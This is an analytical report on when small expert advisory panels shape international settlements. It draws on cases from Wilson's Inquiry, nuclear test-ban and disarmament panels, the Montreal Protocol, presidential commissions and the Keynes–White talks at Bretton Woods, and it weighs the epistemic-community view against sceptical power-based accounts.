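# Do small expert advisory panels influence major international settlements, and under what conditions?

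## What advisory panels do and what counts as influence

An advisory panel is a small group of experts whom a government asks for advice without giving them the power to decide. For more than a century, governments have consulted such panels when preparing settlements, which are agreements that end a conflict or set rules among states on a major matter. In 1917 Woodrow Wilson had a staff of scholars prepare the American case for the coming peace conference. Dwight Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House in 1957, and its panels soon began working on a nuclear test ban. In 1995 the British and Irish governments asked three outsiders how Northern Ireland's armed groups might give up their weapons.

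Scholars disagree about whether groups like these change what states sign, and the evidence makes this hard to settle. Panel members may wrongly conclude that a clause they recommended is in the treaty because of them. The leader may have wanted the clause before appointing them, or an ally or a ministry may have pressed for the same thing. Christensen (2022), in *Studying expert influence*, writes that any method that compares advice with decisions has this weakness, because a match may reflect the work of other people with similar preferences.

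It is much harder to establish what a leader would have done without advice than to show that the leader received it. Wilson's scholars, known as the Inquiry, are an example. Langbart, in *World War I Foreign Policy Records, Part II*, writes that Wilson used their studies when he drafted the territorial parts of the Fourteen Points, his peace programme. Glant, in *The Inquiry and the Paris Peace Conference*, calls it a popular myth that the Inquiry took an active part in forming American war policy. Both can be right if Wilson took his facts from the scholars and his aims from elsewhere.

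### Access, adoption and influence

Access is the ability to put advice before the leader, directly or through one trusted official. The Inquiry had indirect access. Glant writes that Wilson did not want to consult its members, and that his confidant Edward House chose the staff and filtered their proposals. Advisers in that position depend on that official's judgement and loyalty as much as on their own arguments.

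An advisory panel has influence if its advice changes the outcome. This is hard to prove, because nobody can rerun a negotiation without the experts. Christensen uses a slightly different definition, adapted from one that Dür (2008) applied to lobbies in *Measuring interest group influence*: the ability of experts to shape a policy decision in line with preferences that come from their knowledge. Two of his points also apply to settlements. Experts need some independence from the people they advise, or the preferences are not their own. Influence also includes keeping a policy in place when others are pressing to change it, so a panel that persuades a president not to abandon negotiations has influence even if it contributes no wording to the treaty.

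The adoption rate, which is the share of a panel's recommendations that the government followed for whatever reason, is easier to count but less informative. Suppose a panel makes ten recommendations and the government follows eight, a rate of 80 per cent. If the foreign ministry had already drafted seven of the eight, the panel made a difference with at most one. The rate can also understate a panel's influence. A government may follow only one recommendation in ten, but that one may be a clause that kept the other side from walking out.

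### Four kinds of adviser

A standing committee at the leader's office advises on whatever comes up. The President's Science Advisory Committee is the American model. Eisenhower moved an existing committee into the White House Office in November 1957 and enlarged it, according to the Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977). Its chairman was also the president's special assistant for science and technology, whose main duty was to keep the president informed about those subjects. Members of a standing committee can return to a subject month after month and learn what worries the leader. The leader can also dismiss them, which may make them careful.

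Other panels are formed to answer one question and then dissolve, like the five-member board that wrote the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. The expertise in such groups extends beyond science. The board included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the president of a telephone company and a vice-president of General Electric, according to the membership list in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. A single-question panel has a clear remit, but people often have little obligation to give it their time. A note in the Truman Library (1952) records that in September 1952 members of a later panel on disarmament wanted to ask the Secretary of State whether they should write a report at all, because they feared a leak.

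Experts can also sit inside the negotiating team. The Inquiry's director, Sidney Mezes, described its job as gathering and digesting facts for the statesmen who would decide. According to Glant, several of its members joined the committees in Paris that drew the new borders, where they shaped Allied policy and often took part in decisions. Experts who take part in decisions are no longer only advisers, so the definition of an advisory panel no longer quite fits.

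An international panel draws its members from several countries or answers to more than one government. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Nikita Khrushchev in 1958 to sponsor a conference of scientists on monitoring a test ban. The three-member International Body of 1995–96, led by the former American senator George Mitchell, delivered its report to the British and Irish governments simultaneously, according to the Irish parliamentary debate *Northern Ireland Peace Process* (Oireachtas, 1996). When both sides receive the same finding from the same panel, neither can easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda, though either can still ignore it.

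### From advice to settlement

In *The politics of epistemic communities in international agreements*, Espino (2026) follows expert networks through the initiation, negotiation and implementation of agreements. A finer division is useful for a panel that advises one government, because its advice can fail at more points than these three stages. An invented case illustrates those points. Two countries have fought over a shared river, and the president of the upstream country asks four hydrologists how to divide the water. Her diplomats have always demanded a fixed yearly volume, but the hydrologists recommend shares of the measured flow, with gauges that both sides can read.

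1. The advice reaches the leader. Here it fails if the foreign minister, who prefers the fixed volume, sends the president a one-page summary that omits the shares.
2. The leader's position changes. The president reads the whole report, but she has promised farmers a fixed volume and keeps to it.
3. The government adopts the advice. The president is convinced, the irrigation ministry and the army are not, and the delegation leaves with its old instructions.
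4. The other parties accept it in the text. The delegation proposes shares and gauges. The downstream country regards the gauges as a cover for spying, and the two sides sign a fixed volume after all.
5. The agreement is ratified and lasts. Both governments sign the hydrologists' scheme, and the upstream parliament votes it down. Or parliament approves it, and in the third dry year someone switches off the gauges.

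If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, advice would survive all five about one time in three. These figures are invented, like the river example, but they show why a panel can be persuasive at every stage and still usually fail. If the president had favoured shares before she met the hydrologists, and would have carried the plan through without them, the treaty would still match their recommendation and their adoption rate would be perfect, but they would have had no influence on it.

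### The cases

The six groups in the table differ in size, task and, above all, whom they reported to. The 1946 board had the longest reporting line. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, it worked for a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and the committee passed the plan to the Secretary of State, James Byrnes. Acheson was Secretary himself when he appointed the disarmament panel in April 1952, according to *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list the panel's five members. The Northern Ireland group, the International Body on Arms Decommissioning, describes its remit in its own report (1996).

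| Years | Group and size | Reported to | Question put to it | Agreement signed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917–19 | The Inquiry; 126 appointed members | President Wilson, through House | What are the facts about the territories and claims likely to come before the peace conference? | Treaty of Versailles (1919) and the other peace treaties | Glant; Langbart |
| 1946 | Board of consultants on atomic energy; 5 | Acheson's committee, and through it the Secretary of State | How could an international body control atomic energy? | None | Department of Energy |
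| 1952 | Panel of Consultants on Disarmament; 5 | Secretary of State | What should American disarmament policy be, including at the United Nations? | None | State Department |
| From 1957 | President's Science Advisory Committee; a standing committee with specialist panels | The president | Science and technology in general, including limits on nuclear tests | Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Eisenhower Library |
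| 1958 | Geneva Conference of Experts; several national delegations | The sponsoring governments | Could monitors detect violations of a test ban? | Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | National Security Archive |
| 1995–96 | International Body on Arms Decommissioning; 3 | British and Irish governments | How could armed groups disarm verifiably, and were they committed to doing so? | Belfast Agreement (1998) | International Body on Arms Decommissioning |

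The Inquiry had 126 members, too many for a small panel. This report includes it because Wilson had first thought of a smaller group, its contact with him went through one man, and the experts who mattered most in Paris were few.

Two of the six groups had a channel to a single head of government, two reported to a foreign minister and two answered to several governments. A fair comparison of their influence has to allow for both the reporting line and the difficulty of the problem, because the two vary together across these cases. The groups with a channel to a head of government appear to have had more influence than those that reported to the Secretary of State, whose work ended with nothing signed. But the latter groups both dealt with the control of nuclear weapons between Washington and Stalin's Moscow, where better access to the leader might have changed nothing.

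Whether a settlement was signed is also a crude measure of how far the parties followed a panel's advice. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that the experts of 1958 concluded that monitors could verify a comprehensive ban. The 1963 treaty covered only the atmosphere, outer space and the seas, according to HISTORY.com's *Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2009), so underground tests remained legal. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, the parties accepted the International Body's principles as the basis for talks well before there was a settlement to sign, according to the Quill Project's *Northern Ireland International Body on Arms Decommissioning 1995-1996*.

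### Three views and seven conditions

Haas (1992) argues in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, that leaders who face unfamiliar technical problems turn to like-minded specialists, who then shape how those leaders see their country's interests. Sceptics answer that power and the leaders' own aims determine a settlement's terms, and that leaders pick experts to justify decisions already made, which is known as legitimation. A third view is that advice matters only when the leader listens to the adviser, either in person or through one trusted official.

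The three views partly overlap. Haas himself writes that how far experts' preferences prevail depends strongly on the distribution of power among states. Christensen adds that a commission appointed for symbolic reasons may still change a government's policy, so evidence that a leader wanted political cover does not prove that the experts had no influence. The views do differ in particular situations. For example, if a government does not understand the technical issues and its experts reach only ministry officials, Haas would expect the experts to have some effect through those officials, while those who emphasize access would expect almost none.

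Much of the work on when experts persuade concerns European integration and the environment. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, condenses it into a table of conditions, among them uncertainty, access to all the necessary top decision makers, and rivals who are less cohesive or less sure of their aims. Whether those conditions hold for wars and weapons is an open question, and settlements between states bring in others. Six cases cannot separate seven conditions by counting successes, so most of the evidence has to come from the sequence of events inside each case. The conditions to test are these:

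- Technical uncertainty. Haas has in mind ignorance of how some physical or social process works, such as damage to the ozone layer, and expressly excludes guesses about a rival's intentions. Where leaders understand the options and simply want different things, experts should have less to offer.
- Agreement among the experts. Cross expects a cohesive group to persuade more readily than a divided one. A split panel gives every opponent of its advice an expert to quote.
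- A direct channel to the leader, with as few officials as possible in a position to shorten, delay or soften the advice.
- A leader already inclined to agree. This is the awkward one, because it raises the adoption rate and shrinks the room for influence. A leader who leans towards the advice but has not decided probably leaves the most room; a leader who is already certain leaves almost none.
- Experts on the other side. A foreign government with specialists of its own can check a technical claim without having to trust the country that makes it.
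- Workable verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement. It has to be good enough to catch serious cheating, and the parties also have to be willing to let the inspectors or instruments in.
- Support from those who ratify. A legislature, or voters in a referendum, may never have met the panel and may owe the leader nothing.

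## The view that experts shape agreements when leaders are uncertain

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, gave this view its standard form in 1992, in a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas starts from the epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and knowledge that bears on policy. Such a network is usually much larger than an advisory panel, and no government appoints it, but a panel can be the place where a few of its members meet the people in power. Members of an epistemic community share four things:

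- Values. They agree on why the problem deserves action.
- Causal beliefs. They agree on what produces the problem, and therefore on which policies would lead to which results.
- Tests of validity. They judge evidence by common standards, which they set among themselves.
- A policy project. They direct their professional work at the same set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

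Economists as a profession are not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they share methods but want different things. A particular school of economists, such as the Keynesians, may be one. Campaign groups share values and aims but have no agreed account of causes. Haas therefore expects the experts in an epistemic community to withdraw from a debate if evidence undermines their causal beliefs, and an interest group to carry on.

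Few researchers apply the definition this strictly. In *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) found 638 works that cited Haas's essay, but very few that checked whether a group had all four features. Most used the term loosely for any experts who give policy advice. The size of this literature is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

### From uncertainty to a new idea of the national interest

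Haas's causal argument starts from leaders' uncertainty, which arises when a policy's success depends on what other states choose, or when an action has many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Leaders do not always recognize this uncertainty. They often seek help only after a crisis, though scientists can also prompt them to do so by publishing an alarming result.

The specialists then explain what causes the problem, what would follow from acting or waiting, and sometimes who would gain and lose. A leader may conclude from this that her country has an interest she had not recognized. Other governments hear the same explanation, from their own specialists or from the first government, and their policies begin to converge. If some of the specialists also take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis.

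Haas describes state actors as "uncertainty reducers" as well as pursuers of power. Many scholars of international relations assume that leaders pursue power and wealth and already know how to get them, but a leader who wants power still has to work out which course will bring it. After a shock, she may not know who her allies will be or which strategy will keep her in office, and the usual procedures may have broken down. Haas cites the philosopher Jon Elster's observation that decision makers can at most list the possible outcomes, without assigning probabilities to them. Experts who can rule out some of those outcomes gain influence, even though they command no votes or troops.

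Haas allows that leaders may also use experts to legitimate a policy, or to have someone to blame if it fails. He also reports that earlier studies of scientists in American policymaking had found only slight and passing influence, and that officials tended to decide on political grounds when experts split into camps. He treats Ikenberry's study of the postwar economic settlement as a limiting case, in which experts could agree only on matters removed from the political struggle. Haas's argument concerns whether the experts' account of the problem prevails, and does not require that account to be right.

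### How an American theory reached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Theorists had unusual scope to shape nuclear strategy because nobody had seen a war between two nuclear powers. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that leaders therefore based their expectations of such a war on abstract models developed by an American community of arms control specialists. He traces the specialists' ideas into American politics, then to the Soviet Union, and finally into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the two governments limited their missile defences.

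The treaty rests on the counterintuitive idea that two rivals can both gain by agreeing to leave themselves open to attack. Suppose each can destroy the other even after absorbing a first attack, so neither gains by striking first. If one then builds a defence that could not stop a full attack but might stop the weakened retaliation of a country already hit, it might hope to strike first and survive. Its rival then has a reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis, and both may end up less safe.

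Soviet leaders did not accept this reasoning at first. When the American Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and aggression was not. Five years later his government signed a treaty that allowed each side only two defended sites. The idea could have reached Soviet leaders through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both countries had been meeting since 1957.

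The sequence fits Adler's account, but it also fits a simpler one. By 1972 the United States had begun to build its own missile defence, and both governments faced heavy spending on systems that might not work. Soviet leaders had good reasons to sign even if they had never accepted the theory, and so did Richard Nixon, who had quarrelled with his own science advisers over missile defence. The best evidence for Adler would be records of Soviet officials using the stability argument among themselves before the American programme gave them a bargaining reason to do so. Agreement with American colleagues at a conference is weaker evidence, because it commits the speaker to little.

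In the special issue's conclusion, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, Adler and Haas (1992) describe experts as sources of new policies, channels through which those policies spread, and catalysts when governments choose among them. They add that new international orders may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices that experts helped create. In the missile case, a superpower gave that support, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the idea's appeal from that of the superpower's influence.

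### What governments knew about the ozone layer in 1987

The Montreal Protocol is a better test, because the uncertainty concerned a physical process. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

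By the mid-1980s most specialists accepted the basic chemistry, but they could not say how much ozone would be lost, or when. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes in the stratosphere, of which most models included about 150 or fewer. The modellers were also projecting a hundred years ahead, so their results depended heavily on guesses about the market for refrigerators and spray cans. The projected harm to health was 90 per cent greater if emissions grew at 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew at 1.2 per cent, because over a century the faster rate multiplies annual emissions by about twelve and the slower one by a little more than three.

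In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which the models had not predicted. When governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, they were acting on a forecast, and scientists had not yet settled the cause of the Antarctic loss. The following month Michael McElroy, a Harvard chemist, told a Senate hearing that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) also places major changes in scientific understanding after the protocol's adoption.

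American scientists and officials presented early action as insurance. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so if a government waited for proof, the damage would continue long after it banned the gases. This made uncertainty, usually a reason to delay, a reason to act early. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later defended the treaty in the *Washington Post* under the headline "Acting Before the Disaster".

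Some members of the Reagan administration still opposed controls. In his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Benedick describes a cost-benefit study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers as a turning point. The council concluded that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far outweighed the cost of controls, despite the scientific and economic uncertainties. This was closer to the work of a small advisory panel than anything the atmospheric scientists did, because the council has three members, sits in the president's own office, and restated other people's science in the terms that a White House hostile to regulation used to judge rules. But Benedick wanted the controls, so his account alone can't show that the study changed the decision.

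The signatories agreed to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, and to cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998. They also agreed to freeze consumption of halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

### How much of the protocol the experts explain

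Haas attributes much of the timing and strictness of the controls to the ozone community. He says its members gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to capturing the channels through which governments made decisions. He bases this account on more than thirty-five interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the United Nations Environment Programme is based, and on documents from that programme and the US State Department.

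Haas's chart of the ozone community, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes the scientists Rowland, Molina and Farman, but also Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. This is a difficulty because once the chief negotiator counts as a member, the American position is bound to resemble the community's, whether the science persuaded him or he took up the cause because it suited his bureau or because Congress was pressing for it. Congress was in fact pressing for it. Haas records that Senator John Chafee, who had an ozone bill before the Senate, asked Benedick in May 1987 whether such bills had helped him negotiate a strong treaty, and Benedick said they had.

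Other critics argue that the experts succeeded because DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stood to profit from a treaty. American firms had already lost most of their spray-can market. According to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, a university teaching page, the United States had banned CFC aerosols by October 1978, when DuPont still refused to admit that there was a problem. By 1986 DuPont supported international limits. It had the research staff to develop substitutes, which promised better margins than an old commodity chemical, and a treaty would force its foreign competitors to change as well.

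The timing counts against the simplest version of that argument. DuPont had largely dropped its search for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so they had little market until governments restricted CFCs, and the scientists made the case for restricting them. Profit can explain why DuPont stopped resisting regulation, but not why governments were considering it. Haas regards the community's effect on the United States and DuPont as its most important achievement, because it changed the conditions that other governments and firms faced. This also limits his claim, since a government that joined because the United States and DuPont had acted was responding to power and markets, and its leaders may have learned very little about ozone.

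Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) challenges the idea that agreement among scientists drove the ozone agreement. American and European officials drew different conclusions from the same international scientific assessments, so the assessments alone could not have determined policy. Litfin gives more weight to what she calls knowledge brokers, often officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, who chose which findings to stress and how to express them. She also points out that the negotiators agreed not to discuss the Antarctic ozone hole because nobody could yet explain it, but argues that it still influenced them by making precaution seem reasonable.

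Litfin's argument corrects part of Haas's. Haas also says that experts interpret evidence, but he expects their influence to depend on a consensus about causes, and in 1987 that consensus did not cover the most alarming observation. If Litfin is right, an advisory panel's influence may depend more on the official who turns its findings into a two-page paper than on whether its members are unanimous.

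### Experts also need a winning coalition

Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, objects that Haas and his colleagues offer practically no theory of bargaining, although even a convinced government has to strike a deal with others. He describes an epistemic community as a natural coalition of believers. To get its project adopted, the community has to grow into a winning coalition by recruiting people who do not share its beliefs or who care more about something else.

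Sebenius uses the concept of a zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Experts can create such a zone where none existed. Suppose country A will sign a treaty only if it cuts emissions by at least 40 per cent, while country B will accept a cut of no more than 30 per cent, so no agreement is possible. Scientists then persuade B's ministers that the damage will be worse than they had thought, and B raises its limit to 60 per cent. Both countries would now accept any cut from 40 to 60 per cent. The scientists' findings do not determine whether negotiators choose 42 or 58 per cent, and either choice leaves some party with higher costs.

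In the Montreal talks, Washington began by proposing a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the European Community, home to several large producers, wanted little more than a freeze. The eventual 50 per cent cut was a compromise, and no atmospheric model had given that figure as safe. The Community's schedule of chairmanships helped to produce it, an effect no scientist had planned. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* explains that a committee of the past, present and future chairs of the Community's environment ministers drafted its position, and that the chair changed every six months. When the rotation left Britain out, the committee could support tighter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full body, which worked by consensus.

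Haas describes policymaking under uncertainty as more learning than bargaining. Dunlop argues that if Sebenius is right, experts have to do both, and may achieve most through allies who are better at politics. However, experts who compromise on a finding to win support no longer offer the independent judgement that made them worth consulting.

The evidence best supports the view that different groups shaped different parts of the ozone treaty. Scientists put the problem on the agenda and established the direction policy should take. Economists and officials made the case in terms that Washington would accept, and negotiators set the numbers by bargaining. The scientists' part meets the test of influence, because without the 1974 discovery there would have been nothing to negotiate in 1987. But that influence came from a research community working over thirteen years, and a handful of advisers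 working for a few months is unlikely to match it.

### Whether a united group does better

Mai'a Davis Cross shifted attention from conditions outside expert groups to relations within them. She criticizes earlier research for mostly studying single groups of scientists and for treating an epistemic community as something that either exists or does not. She argues that these communities vary in strength and that their influence depends mainly on internal cohesion. She treats professionalism as their central attribute, so they can include diplomats and soldiers as well as scientists. She also understands uncertainty more broadly than Haas does and stresses that experts and governments often strengthen each other.

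Some of the studies she reviews suggest that timing also matters. Drake and Nicolaïdis found that experts on trade in services persuaded governments to bring services into the world trade talks, when ministers did not speak of services as trade. Once the governments were convinced, the experts' influence faded. Zito studied acid rain policy in the European Union, choosing the EU as an easy test because outsiders can reach its institutions at many points. They can also lose at many points. He concluded that experts were more likely to have influence early on. The ozone case fits this pattern, since scientists were prominent in defining the problem and negotiators set the percentages.

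Adler's account of arms control specialists fits poorly with the cohesion hypothesis. He describes them as an aggregation of factions that shared common ground against various rivals, yet if he is right, they changed the policy of two superpowers. Perhaps a group needs to agree only on the point that the leader has to decide. Strategists who disagreed about the right number of missiles could still all tell a president that missile defences were dangerous.

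Cohesion within a group of experts also does not produce agreement between groups. Dunlop's own research on growth hormones in farming found that expert communities in Europe and the United States interpreted the same scientific evidence in opposite ways, and each side used its experts to justify keeping its own rules. Youde describes a community of AIDS experts in South Africa facing a "counter-epistemic community" that explained the disease differently and favored different policies. For a settlement between states, unity among one country's experts may matter less than whether the experts on both sides accept the same tests of evidence.

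It is also hard to tell whether agreement among experts causes their influence. Experts agree more easily when the evidence is good, and governments accept good evidence more easily, so the quality of the evidence may explain both. The best test would compare a united group with a divided one on the same question, but such pairs are rare. With a small panel, unlike a large research network, the leader or her staff choose the members, so a unanimous report may mean only that they chose people who already agreed.

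## The view that power decides and leaders choose their experts

Sceptics point out that a leader decides whether to consult experts, whom to consult and what to do with their answer. A president can appoint people who are known to share his view of a proposed treaty. This can work even with honest experts, since a minister can often predict what an economist will recommend from what she has already published. If the leader has already decided, the experts can still provide impartial-sounding reasons for the choice or give the leader more time.

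The sceptics add that the stronger state's interests determine what enters the text, so a panel's recommendation is adopted when it happens to suit that state. A government may change its experts' plan before the other side sees it, as when Bernard Baruch changed the American plan for atomic energy in 1946. During the talks, the state that needs an agreement least can refuse the terms it dislikes.

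### What presidents gain from commissions

Much of the evidence about why leaders appoint experts comes from American presidential commissions, which deal mostly with domestic matters. The political scientist Amy Zegart examined every presidential commission from a twenty-year period. In KPBS's *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions* (2010), she says they are "almost worthless in terms of policy impact" but have tremendous political value.

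Part of that value is delay. As a candidate in 2008, Barack Obama mocked John McCain's proposal for a commission on the financial crisis as Washington's way of saying "we'll get back to you later". He later created several commissions as president. Zegart gives a more charitable explanation for their use. Presidents have more problems than time, and they turn to commissions for problems the existing bureaucracy cannot solve.

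Zegart's earlier *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004) sorts commissions by purpose. Presidents use some to win public support for their plans, some to give officials new facts and ideas, and others to bring rival factions to a compromise. A president who wants new facts may change his mind when he gets them, so some commissions could influence decisions even if her low estimate of their overall effect is right.

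Presidents also misjudge the people they appoint. After riots in Detroit in 1967, Lyndon Johnson created a commission on civil disorders under Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois. Its members blamed white institutions for creating the ghetto and implied that Johnson's social programmes were failing. Their report sold more than two million copies but produced no significant change in policy, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2011). *Presidential Commissions and National Security* (Kitts, 2005) describes other presidents who hoped a commission would calm a crisis but received a damning report. The Kerner case counts against the claim that leaders can predict what a commission will conclude, but it supports the sceptics' view that panels have little influence, because Johnson could ignore a report he had failed to control.

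*Terrorism and National Security Reform* (Tama 2011) is the main dissent from this view. It argues that commissions can bring about real change, above all in a crisis, when politicians feel pressure to act and cannot agree on what to do. One example is the commission on intelligence that George W. Bush created in February 2004, nine days after the weapons inspector David Kay testified to the Senate about Iraq. Tama calls Bush's motive deeply political and says that expectations were low. Yet in June 2005 the White House accepted 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations (95 per cent). This suggests that a president who appoints a panel for political cover may later use its advice, though it does not prove that the commission had influence, since Congress had already begun to reorganize the intelligence agencies.

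Commissions may also provide less political cover than presidents hope. *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* reports four survey experiments in which people approved of a president about equally whether he acted alone or created a commission. They also didn't expect a commission's policies to work better. If leaders do gain cover from experts, they probably gain it more with legislators, allies and other insiders than with the general public.

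### Telling advice from justification

Officials rarely admit that they commissioned advice for show, so a researcher has to infer their purpose from what they do with it. Christina Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguishes three uses of research:

- Instrumental use. Officials want to know something that will help them do their job better.
- Substantiating use. They want support for a policy they already prefer. This is closest to what legitimation means in the debate about advisory panels.
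- Legitimizing use. They want to show that their organization is competent and deserves its powers, almost regardless of what the research finds.

Boswell expects officials to treat research differently depending on why they want it. Those who want to learn choose topics on which they have to act, read the results closely and do not much care who else knows about them. Those who want support for their side choose disputed topics, take little interest in the methods and publicize the findings that help them. Those who want their organization to look well informed advertise the research widely, and policymakers may barely read it.

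She applied these tests to the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 with the stated aim of improving policy through research. She interviewed officials, sent questionnaires and sat in on meetings. Few of the staff who wrote policy knew the network's studies. One study, on the reception of asylum seekers, came out in May 2006, when the relevant directive was already in force. Meanwhile, the Commission printed many brochures and sent reports to members of the European Parliament.

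Boswell chose an organization and a subject where she expected research to be used symbolically, so the case shows that such uses exist but not how common they are. The officials' purposes also changed after a disappointing first study. They began to choose topics relevant to upcoming decisions, and senior officials hoped that joint studies would get governments used to discussing subjects they had refused to negotiate.

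Boswell also limits the sceptical view by arguing that research helps to justify a policy only where the people in dispute accept evidence as a way of settling it. An endorsement is unconvincing if everyone knows that the expert would have endorsed anything, so a leader who wants a convincing one has to appoint experts who might disagree.

### The plans of Keynes and White

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed on rules for exchange rates and on an International Monetary Fund to lend to countries short of foreign currency. Much of the text came from two years of talks between British and American economists. John Maynard Keynes had an office at the British Treasury, and Harry Dexter White ran foreign economic policy at the US Treasury. Both led their countries' delegations, so they had far more authority than members of an advisory panel.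 If Keynes could not get his terms from a stronger state, a panel would have had even less chance.

Both men wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1930s. A country that imports more than it exports eventually runs short of gold and foreign currency. It can then cut spending at home, which puts people out of work, or restrict imports, which spreads the problem to other countries. International credit gives it time to adjust less painfully. The two plans differed over how much credit to provide and who should bear the risk.

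In *A World Economy Restored*, Ikenberry (1992) explains that Keynes proposed an international clearing union with its own currency, called bancor. Countries in deficit would pay with bancor, and countries in surplus would have to accept it. White proposed a fund to which every member would subscribe a fixed amount, so a surplus country would risk no more than its subscription.

An example with invented figures shows why this mattered. Suppose ten countries may each overdraw $2.5 billion at the clearing union, and nine of them spend it all in the tenth. The tenth country has then shipped $22.5 billion of goods in return for bancor. If it had instead subscribed $2.5 billion to White's fund, the others could have drawn no more than $2.5 billion of its currency. Both governments expected the United States to be in the tenth country's position.

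| Point of difference | Keynes's plan | White's plan | Bretton Woods text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New currency | Bancor, for payments between central banks | No new currency for such payments; members subscribe to a fund | No new currency; members subscribe gold and their own currencies |
| Size of credits | $25–30 billion | At least $5 billion in the draft published in 1943 | Subscriptions of $8.8 billion |
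| Duties of surplus countries | Accept bancor up to the total available; pay a charge on excess reserves | Contribute no more than the subscription | Contribute no more than the subscription; deficit countries do most of the adjusting |

The text followed White on the currency and on the limit to creditors' obligations, and it came much closer to his figure than to Keynes's on the size of credits. The breakthrough came in September 1943, when the British gave up the idea that creditors should have unlimited liability. Lionel Robbins, an economist on the British side, later recalled that once they had accepted that unlimited liability was politically impossible, the rest was a compromise between friends. Keynes was a much more celebrated economist than White, so professional prestige does not explain the result.

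National interest explains the disagreement between Britain and the United States over credits. Britain expected to end the war heavily in deficit and wanted generous credits, which the United States expected to supply. Richard Gardner's *Sterling-Dollar Diplomacy* (1956), still the standard history when Ikenberry wrote, treats the talks largely as a clash between officials with different national interests. Ikenberry puts more weight on what the experts shared, but he too attributes their disagreements over credits and creditors' duties more to domestic circumstances than to professional judgement. White also needed an agreement that a Congress reluctant to spend would ratify.

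The British did win more freedom for countries to change their exchange rates, which mattered to a government that blamed the return to gold in 1925 for unemployment. The Articles of Agreement also allowed the Fund to declare a currency scarce, after which other members could restrict their purchases from the country that issued it. This clause threatened the United States more than any other country, yet it came from an American draft. The idea that each side's experts simply pressed for whatever suited their own country does not explain the clause, although the Fund never invoked it.

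### Why the monetary talks succeeded

Ikenberry, who takes the contrary view, begins with a failure to agree on trade. In the summer of 1941, Keynes went to Washington to negotiate the terms of American wartime aid. The State Department wanted Britain to promise to end imperial preference, which set lower tariffs within the British Empire. Keynes objected that the proposed clause would tie Britain to a nineteenth-century formula and went home without an agreement.

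That autumn he dropped the idea of hard bargaining country by country and began to design an international institution. In December the American Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked White for a plan of his own. The negotiations then moved from trade to money, and from the State Department to the Treasury.

Here the economists agreed on many points. They wanted stable currencies that people could exchange freely, an international fund to help countries through temporary shortages, and rules that left governments free to pursue full employment. In July 1942 White told a British official that the experts should agree on objectives before the policymakers came in. He saw no need for the experts to bargain, because he thought the major countries had the same long-term interests.

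Their plan also attracted people who otherwise disagreed. Supporters of free trade welcomed it as a commitment to more trade, and supporters of economic planning saw it as Keynesian management on a world scale. Ikenberry thinks this political appeal mattered more than deference to the economists' knowledge. That appeal gave the experts the winning coalition that Sebenius thought an epistemic community needed.

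Ikenberry says his argument fails if political leaders already had well-developed plans and merely called in like-minded specialists to refine them, or if the leaders would have reached roughly the same settlement without the experts.

Some evidence supports the first possibility. Morgenthau distrusted bankers and filled his department with economists who sympathized with the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of government intervention in the economy. Bankers who favoured looser agreements linked to gold had little chance of a hearing. John Williams, an economist who wanted to extend a 1936 currency agreement, dropped out of the main planning group outside government. Morgenthau's recruiting had in effect excluded one kind of answer. But he disliked Keynesian ideas about public spending, and he chose only the general direction of the plan, leaving the design to his staff. Nothing in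 Ikenberry's account suggests that he had a detailed monetary plan before he asked White for one.

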